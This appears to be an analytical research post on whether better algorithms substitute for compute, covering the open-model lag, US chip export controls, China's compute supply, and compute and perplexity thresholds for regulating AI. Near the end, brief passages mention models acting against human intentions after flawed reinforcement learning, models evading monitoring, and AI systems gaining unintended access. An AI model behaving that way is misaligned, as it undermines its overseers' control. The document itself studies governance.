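Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* describes it as surprising that the closed models' lead has not grown, given how much more compute their developers have. OpenAI, for example, spent 23 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as Zhipu and 35 times as much as MiniMax did over roughly similar periods.

However, a constant lag doesn't require any substitution. Suppose a follower always has a fixed fraction of the leader's compute and gets every new method at the same time. Its effective compute grows as fast as the leader's, so it stays the same number of years behind:

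lag = ln R / ln(g_c · g_a)

R is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, g_c is the yearly growth in both developers' compute, and g_a is the yearly gain from better algorithms and data at the follower's scale. The table shows the lag for a tenfold compute gap.

| Growth in compute | Algorithmic gain | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5× a year | None at the follower's scale | 18 months |
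| 4.5× a year | 3× a year | 11 months |
| 4.5× a year | 10× a year | 7 months |
| 2× a year | 3× a year | 15 months |

The 10× figure is Epoch AI's best guess for software progress including post-training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. If it is right, a developer with a tenth of the compute and no special advantage should lag by seven months. A lag of three or four months would be shorter than expected, but unreleased models and tuning for public tests could explain much of the difference.

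The first row can be used to test the most pessimistic view of scale dependence, that new methods help only at the leaders' scale. If that were true, Chinese models would be about a year and a half behind. Even the longest estimates of their lag for 2026 are well below that, so followers must be gaining from methods that work at their own scale, or from data and distilled answers.

Epoch AI's data show that the gap in training compute has widened somewhat while the lag has stayed fairly steady. This could mean that followers have become better at making up for missing compute, or that the lag has grown too little to measure. Doubling the compute gap would add only about three months to the lag in the second row of the table, a change too small to detect reliably because existing estimates differ by more than that.

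Comparing individual models gives more direct evidence of substitution. The table uses Epoch AI's training compute estimates and capabilities index. The last row uses a later edition of the index.

| Chinese model | American model | American compute ÷ Chinese compute | Scores (Chinese, American) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 88 | 139.3, 138.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 8 | 141.8, 141.6 |
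| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 11 | 148.2, 150.0 |

The 88-fold difference is the least informative, because Epoch AI considers Grok 3 inefficient for its size. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5. Over that time, general progress of 3× a year would account for a factor of 1.7, and progress of 10× a year for a factor of 3. This leaves a factor of roughly four to seven unexplained. Distillation could explain much of it, and so could an overestimate of GPT-5's compute, since Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative.

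US companies can train models efficiently too. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, close to the 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1's May update, and Epoch AI gives the two models similar scores. OpenAI can therefore combine efficient training methods with far more compute than Chinese companies have.

Similar benchmark scores may also overstate how far followers have caught up. According to Interconnects, closed models tend to be more reliable and more generally useful than open models with the same scores. Followers may therefore have saved less compute than the scores suggest, because their models may need more of it to do as well outside the benchmarks.

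## Export controls as a test of substitution

If better algorithms can fully replace chips, Chinese developers should stay close to American developers no matter how few advanced chips they can buy. The closest thing to a real-world test is the United States' restrictions on exports of those chips to China, which began in October 2022. The test is messy because Chinese developers kept getting advanced chips throughout.

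### From chip speed to rented computers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes the controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

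The first rule restricted only chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The H800 stayed legal because its links ran at only 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, BIS dropped the link test and restricted fast chips regardless of link speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only 15% of the H100's TPP but reads its memory faster than the H100 does. It is slow for pretraining but good at generating text for users.

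| Date | What BIS changed | What Chinese developers could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links | H800 |
| October 2023 | Restricted fast arithmetic alone, and sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad | H20, and rented chips abroad |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, a part that most AI chips need | Memory already in stock |
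| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Rented chips, and the H20 again from July |
| January 2026 | Began to judge applications for chips like the H200 case by case | H200, with a licence |
| November 2026 | Restricted large-scale rental abroad and exports to five more countries | Smaller rentals |

Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Together, those chips were about as fast as 220,000 H100s. When the United States lifted its H20 restriction in July 2025, China itself restricted imports of the chip, so part of China's chip shortage results from its own government's choice.

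### The November 2026 rule

In 2009, BIS concluded that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that the seller knows will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that start serving such customers later need a licence too. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia,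 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling, unless the buyer is an American company. It repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced. The rule's summary mentions no change to the policy on H200s.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or a group of linked ones. That is about 760 H100s. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek reached with V3, they could do 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, a fifth of V4-Pro's pretraining compute. In a year they would supply 6.7 million chip-hours, 80% of what the Allen Institute used to develop the whole Olmo 3 family. The threshold therefore leaves room for many experiments but not for a frontier training run. If the best methods pay off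 mainly in large runs, limiting the chips in linked data centres hurts a developer more than losing the same number of scattered chips would.

Two gaps remain. A company could apparently rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may also still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

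The rule is in force but not yet final. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

### Why the effects come late

A ban on new chip exports doesn't remove the chips developers already have. DeepSeek released V3 fourteen months after BIS banned exports of the H800s used to train it. V3 therefore tested what a developer could do with slow links between advanced chips, rather than without advanced chips at all.

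Even a complete ban would work slowly, as a rough calculation shows. Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s and the rest of the world about 20 million. Suppose that in 2026 China had received only Huawei's output, equal to 880,000 H100s, while everyone else received Nvidia's, equal to 23 million. The gap in new chips would have been 26-fold, but the gap in total chips would have grown only from 10-fold to 15-fold. If the leaders' compute grows by a factor of 2 to 4.5 each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, the wider gap would put Chinese developers another two or three months behind, too little to show up clearly in measurements of their lag.

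China's imports of AI chips never stopped, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect.

Trade statistics are another way to look for smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues note that the servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them, so the difference points to goods that passed through other countries. Ordinary servers, which are legal, account for some of it. But servers from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which fits AI servers much better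 than ordinary ones.

It is unclear whether smuggling is still growing. Nanos and colleagues find that the average value jumped in 2026. A researcher cited in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) thinks smuggling peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, but says smugglers may have become better at hiding it.

### Huawei's output

Chinese-made chips are the only source of computing power that US rules on sales and rentals cannot cut off directly. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and its chips are much faster on average, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

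Even this output depends partly on foreign parts. High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 production by where the memory comes from:

| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much usable memory as Chinese factories make would raise Huawei's 2028 output only to about 11% of Nvidia's.

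The shortage of fast memory is worst for work that generates a lot of text. Huawei designed its 950PR, the chip with slower memory, for reading a user's prompt, which needs more arithmetic per byte of data than writing the answer. Serving users and reinforcement learning both depend on writing answers quickly.

### How much compute China has

Estimates of Chinese companies' total compute differ mostly in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts the chips these companies own, excluding smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

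| Source | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips owned at the end of 2025, except smuggled ones | Just over 5% of the world total |
| EconoTimes, citing a researcher | China's share of world AI computing | About 10% (United States: about 70%) |
| ChinaTalk | All chips, including those rented abroad | 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8–4.8 million) |

As a check, a second ChinaTalk analyst added up the computing work that Chinese companies need to do and also got 2.8 million. The analysts didn't share their numbers beforehand, but the second admits to a lot of guesswork.

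China as a whole has enough chips for a frontier training run. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of today's largest, would occupy roughly 190,000 H100s, or 7% of ChinaTalk's total, for three months at the speed DeepSeek reached with V3. But many companies share those chips and also need them for experiments and customers. By comparison, OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that China's domestic chips are scattered among developers and often defective, which makes them even harder to combine.

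### The delays of late 2026

Several Chinese companies' plans slipped in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The Business Times, gives the most detailed account. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

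Even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last, releasing a model every twelve months instead of every six would add three months to a company's average lag.

All of this comes from unnamed sources. Two confirmed that GLM-5.5 was late, but only one explained why, saying that American companies' measures against distillation had held it up and that the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters. The News International also reports, without naming a source, that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

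According to EconoTimes, Tencent said publicly that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said that its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028 and that it would train its next model on Chinese chips. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames the US restrictions and expects the gap to widen over the next two years as American companies adopt faster Nvidia chips, but gives no figure for its size.

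The November rule can't have caused most of these delays by itself. It had been in force for a week when Reuters reported that GLM-5.5 was late, and existing rentals could continue until February. Suppliers had begun to withdraw earlier. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to have at least 51% non-Chinese business. Nanos and colleagues report that, after the rule came out, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and banks paused loans for related data centres.

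Prices also suggest that chips have become scarcer in China. Downing gives a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s, a recent Nvidia chip. Meanwhile, the price of renting a B300 fell 7% from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, as Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

This evidence doesn't separate the effects of chip rules from those of measures against distillation, since both tightened at about the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also treats them as a combined setback. GLM-5.5 is four times as large as Zhipu's previous model, and a project like that can run late for ordinary engineering reasons. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week. Zhipu says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model perform like one with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is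 true, it is the kind of substitution that critics of the controls expect.

### Do the controls work?

Critics argue that export controls defeat their own purpose by pushing Chinese developers to become more efficient. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution made this case after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the methods Chinese companies have published. In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure because Nvidia had lost much of the Chinese market and Chinese companies had gained a reason to develop their own chips. The critics' argument is strongest over the long run, because a Chinese chip industry with guaranteed customers could eventually make American controls irrelevant.

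Scale-dependent gains weaken the critics' case. Scarcity may produce better methods, but if those methods work best in large training runs, American companies gain more from them once they are public. The controls would then encourage efficiency and still preserve the American lead. The critics would be right only if Chinese developers found methods that they kept secret or that mainly helped small runs. The record supports the critics only on the claim that scarcity leads to better methods. DeepSeek did become more efficient because of the slow links between its chips, but it published its methods, and Chinese models have stayed months behind the frontier.

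Supporters reply that controls take time to work and that the government should close the gaps in them. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, a research institute, stressed in early 2025 that Chinese companies were still using chips they had bought before the rules tightened. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued at the time that DeepSeek's chips were a mix of some that had not yet been banned, some that had shipped before a ban and probably some that had been smuggled. On this view, V3 shows that the rules had gaps but provides little evidence about what tight rules would do.

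If algorithmic gains depend on scale, export controls should eventually widen the capability gap, especially when a new method rewards very large training runs. The gap has not widened so far. The lag was fairly steady until late 2026, and the recent delays fit the prediction but are mostly forecasts. The argument could also become impossible to refute if its supporters can always say that the effect is still to come. With rented chips restricted and Huawei's stockpile running out, they should expect a visible effect by about 2028. An unchanged lag by then would be strong evidence against the argument, unless smuggling had made up for the shortage of chips.

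Another possibility is that controls limit a developer's other uses of its chips more than they limit any single training run. A company can reserve enough chips for one large run, but then it has fewer for experiments and customers. If so, Chinese developers would still release competitive models, but the models would come out less often, cost more to use and rely more on methods others have tested. Having fewer chips for experiments would matter more if algorithmic gains depend on scale, because small tests can miss the methods that work best at large scale.

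This view fits the record best. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro but said it lacked the capacity to serve the model widely. Alibaba expects slower cloud growth, and Moonshot fears longer intervals between releases. This view is also compatible with the supporters' view, since fewer experiments now could lead to worse models in a few years.

The years since 2022 are a poor test of strongly scale-dependent gains, because every leading developer already had transformers when the controls began. Mixture-of-experts models have spread since then, but their gain grows slowly with compute. Reinforcement learning may depend more strongly on scale, but nobody has measured it well enough to say. The model Alibaba plans to train on Chinese chips will be a more direct test if the company reports how much compute it used.

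## Training-compute thresholds and caps

Export controls limit which developers can get chips, while several laws use training compute to decide which models must meet safety rules. Compute is convenient for this because developers can calculate it before training begins but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. However, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so over time they can train increasingly capable models without reaching a fixed threshold.

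### Three laws and a proposed treaty

| Rule | Threshold | What it requires above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security measures | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Public reports on new models, and incident reports | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Published safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours, from large developers | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
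| Proposed treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing, because it bans the training run | Proposal only |

Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model isn't dangerous enough to need the Act's extra rules, and the Commission can apply those rules to a model below the threshold because of its test results or number of users. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

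California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's governor negotiated amendments that made the RAISE Act similar to SB 53.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) a threat to human survival. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely.

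The 10²⁴ FLOP cap would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, which used over three times as much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an approved list. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, including any further training of existing models. DeepSeek's R1 might have exceeded that cap. Its 147,000 chip-hours would amount to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP at the speed of V3's pretraining, although reinforcement learning usually performs fewer operations per chip-hour.

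To stop secret training runs, the treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their peak speed, they would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

### How fast a threshold erodes

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that needs C FLOP today will need C/rᵗ after t years. Scher and colleagues assume r = 3, so a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 10²⁵/27, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, after three years.

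Forethought gives a slower rate for a world in which compute stays constant, with the requirement halving about every 13 months. Three years contain 2.8 such halvings, so the same capability would still take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times as much as under the first assumption. The difference matters for the limit on unmonitored chips too:

| Fall in required compute | Needed in three years for what takes 10²⁵ FLOP today | Time 16 H100s would then need for what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today |
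|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 years |
| Half every 37 months | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.6 years |
| Half every 13 months | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9 months |
| 3× a year | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 weeks |
| 10× a year | 10²² FLOP | 2 days |

The 13-month rate is based on the first version of the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, which gave a 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP between 2017 and 2025. Their revised version roughly halved the total gain at the compute used by leading models in 2023. If the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP also fell by half, the requirement would halve about every 15 months and would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years.

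The switch to transformers gave a gain of about 26 times at 10¹⁸ FLOP, according to the revised curves, and developers can't repeat it. Dividing the total gain of 155 times by 26 leaves about 6 times over eight years, which corresponds to the 37-month row. This calculation mixes figures from two versions of the paper, so it is only a rough guide to how slow progress might be without another discovery of that size.

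All of these slower rates are based on loss and leave out better training data and post-training. Regulators care about what a model can do, and the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen faster. The 10× row uses Epoch AI's best guess for software progress, including post-training. Among the large developers that Mertens and colleagues studied, the compute needed for a fixed score fell even faster, partly through distillation.

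The threefold rate could also be too high. It comes from a 2024 regression by Ho and colleagues, and Whitfill's first-pass correction for selection bias would reduce it to 13% a year. With estimates this far apart, a legislature can't choose a threshold now and expect it to mean the same thing in 2029. SB 53 deals with this by having a state agency recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

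### What scale dependence would change

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable. They call such bans "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for this one. Steady algorithmic progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. A sudden advance could do the same with little warning; by one estimate, the transformer cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold. And researchers might find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute.

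Forethought argues that scale-dependent gains weaken the case for the ban. If most past progress appeared only because developers kept training larger models, a cap on training runs would also stop much of that progress. The cap would remain effective for longer than the threefold rate implies, and governments would have less need to monitor researchers.

This answers the worry about steady progress well, but the worry about sudden advances much less well. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is 25,000 times the compute of the original transformer experiments, so researchers could discover another method as important as the transformer, and gain a lot from it, without exceeding the cap. The cap would block only the extra gain above 10²⁴ FLOP and any methods that help only above that point. Barnett's study of 36 innovations likewise concluded that caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.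 Developers who knew they could never train anything larger would also have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

Past rates of algorithmic progress may be a poor guide to future ones. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

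Scale dependence better supports the treaty's list of approved methods. If a new method helps most in large runs, keeping it out of runs above 10²² FLOP removes much of its benefit, even if researchers are free to invent it. Inspectors would have to recognise unapproved methods, but they would need to watch far fewer people than under a research ban.

The opposite policy, letting training compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress, looks worse. Forethought discusses one such proposal, *AI 2040*, in which training runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. If a method's gain grew with compute as C^0.28, like the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, a threefold gain at the start would grow to more than 140-fold by the end. Such a method would be very hard to overlook. Larger runs might also reveal methods that nobody can detect today. Holding back algorithmic progress would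 therefore require preventing increasingly obvious discoveries.

Caps have a related problem, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls an overhang. Developers can keep discovering methods they aren't allowed to use fully. If the limit is later relaxed, or one company breaks it, capability can jump. Scale-dependent gains make the jump bigger. Raising a compute cap 100-fold would give developers 100 times the compute and, with the same C^0.28 growth, would also multiply the gain from a method discovered under the cap by 3.6.

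Larsen and colleagues still favour limits. They point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang, and that an overhang does net harm only if the later acceleration outweighs the time gained. Governments could also raise a cap in small steps.

### Models that a compute threshold misses

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best closed models, yet its pretraining used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the EU threshold. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so V4-Pro may well be above the threshold. R1's post-training took 5.5% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining, and a similar effort could easily put V4-Pro over. Whether the EU's strictest rules apply to one of the strongest open models could therefore depend on how its compute is counted. California's threshold is ten times higher, and V4-Pro is far below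 it.

Distilled models are harder to cover with a compute threshold because the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student. Generating the teacher's answers for DeepSeek's distilled models took only about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so counting that compute makes little difference. Training R1, the teacher, took more than 10,000 times as much.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. But fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model would cost only about $3,000, assuming the speed and hourly price of V3's training. A lower limit would cover such models, but it would also cover those of many hobbyists.

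Distillation is less of a problem for a worldwide cap. It can spread the abilities of existing models to smaller ones, but it does much less to advance the frontier if nobody is allowed to train a stronger teacher model.

Reasoning models create another gap. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that laws on frontier AI largely assume that developers make progress by scaling up pretraining, while companies have turned to methods such as longer reasoning during use. SB 53 and the EU AI Act do count reinforcement learning towards their thresholds, but a small amount of it can have a large effect. If Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate for reasoning models holds, a developer could pretrain a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and add 20% for reinforcement learning. The model would stay below the EU threshold but perform on some tests like one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

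Part of that improvement comes from longer answers, and none of the three laws counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. Counting it would be hard, because the same model might run for ten seconds on one customer's question and for an hour on another's.

Even so, compute remains useful as a first filter. If reinforcement learning works best on well-pretrained models, as chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest, the most capable reasoning models will still tend to come from large pretraining runs. Some errors in both directions are acceptable for a threshold that only triggers testing, but not for a cap meant to prevent superintelligence.

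### Perplexity as a yardstick

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes limits on how well models predict text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A loss of 0.69, for example, means a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Under this proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss on its own test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. On 30 November 2026, eight days after the post, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how capable AI may become, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much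 smarter than people AI can get*).

A perplexity limit would solve much of the erosion problem. In the earlier comparison, a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP had the same loss as an LSTM trained with 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute cap set between those two amounts would allow only the transformer, while a perplexity limit would allow both models or neither. The compute allowed under a perplexity limit falls automatically as pretraining methods improve, whether or not the gains depend on scale. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

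Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" but gave three reasons why it is a poor basis for a limit.

The main objection to a perplexity limit is that it ignores reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A compute threshold would probably have done the same, because GPT-4.5's pretraining run was so large.

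A perplexity limit can miss much of a developer's progress. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of its progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Loss then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. A change of tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, may have distorted the earlier part of the loss curve.

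In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure this gap. Among open reasoning models with equally good base models, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open frontier (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). On that evidence, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to closed models. Under a real limit, companies would put more effort into post-training, which could make progress faster than this estimate. They might also run out of improvements sooner if further post-training requires better base models. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

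Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse without making the model weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z can be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite. An auditor would notice this trick at once. To catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data, or train the model a little further and see whether its loss drops suddenly.

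It isn't always clear what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues mention multi-token prediction, which changes what the model learns to predict. In DeepSeek's test on its larger model, this barely changed the loss but raised the programming score by nine points. DeepSeek wasn't subject to a perplexity limit, but a developer who was would have a strong incentive to look for methods like this.

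Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 180 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.8 and 1.2. Dividing total loss by the number of bytes instead removes this difference. The companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce fairly easily.

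Kaplan's third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining will lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic says it has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss along with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

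### Testing models and regulating companies

Kaplan's extra measures are capability tests, which directly measure the abilities a regulator worries about. They can catch a dangerous model however little compute it took, including a distilled one. But they come after training, when a company may already be using the model internally or a thief may have copied it. Scher and colleagues prefer a conservative compute cap because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Tests also cover only the dangers somebody thought to test for, which is a serious limitation if Pachocki is right that the next important capabilities are unknown.

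Other rules apply to companies. A revenue threshold like SB 53's doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, and it covers the developers most likely to train frontier models. It exempts small companies with little money for paperwork, but a small company can also own a dangerous model. The voluntary agreement that President Trump and AI executives signed on 29 September 2026 also applies to particular companies. It includes independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining unintended access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

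Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose limiting how companies divide their compute. Each company would log its GPU-hours by purpose, let auditors check the log, and publish the share spent on making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. They admit that the basic version would be too easy to cheat but believe that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

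Limiting a company to using 20% of its compute for AI research and training would restrict experiments as well as final training runs, so it would slow the discovery of new methods without banning research. Setting the limit wouldn't require guessing how fast algorithms improve. But 20% of a leading company's compute is still far more than most developers trying to catch up have, and the company could quickly move the rest back to research if the agreement collapsed.
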